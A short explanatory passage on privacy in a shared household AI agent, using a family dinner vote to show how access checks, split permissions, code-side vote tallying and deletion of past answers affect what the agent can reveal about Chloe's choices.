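The access checks wouldn't help much either. Ana, Ben and Chloe use the same agent and resources, so each of them would pass both checks for every shared entry. Chloe wants to limit what two particular people learn from her, but the checks only limit access to information from restricted sources.

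A household agent could give each answer two permissions, one for using it in a decision and one for showing it to others. Ordinary code could then read all three private answers, count the votes and pass only the result to the language model. Chloe's vote would count, and the model couldn't reveal it because it would never receive it. Ana might still deduce Chloe's vote from the dinner that was chosen.

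Deleting answers would remain difficult. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of 91 long conversations among several people, found that agents struggled to be useful while also respecting access limits and forgetting what people had asked them to delete. If the agent uses a rule that carries past losses forward and Chloe has it delete her old votes, the weights it calculated from them still affect who wins next week. Recalculating the weights without her votes could change Ana's and Ben's influence, and that change could reveal how Chloe had voted.
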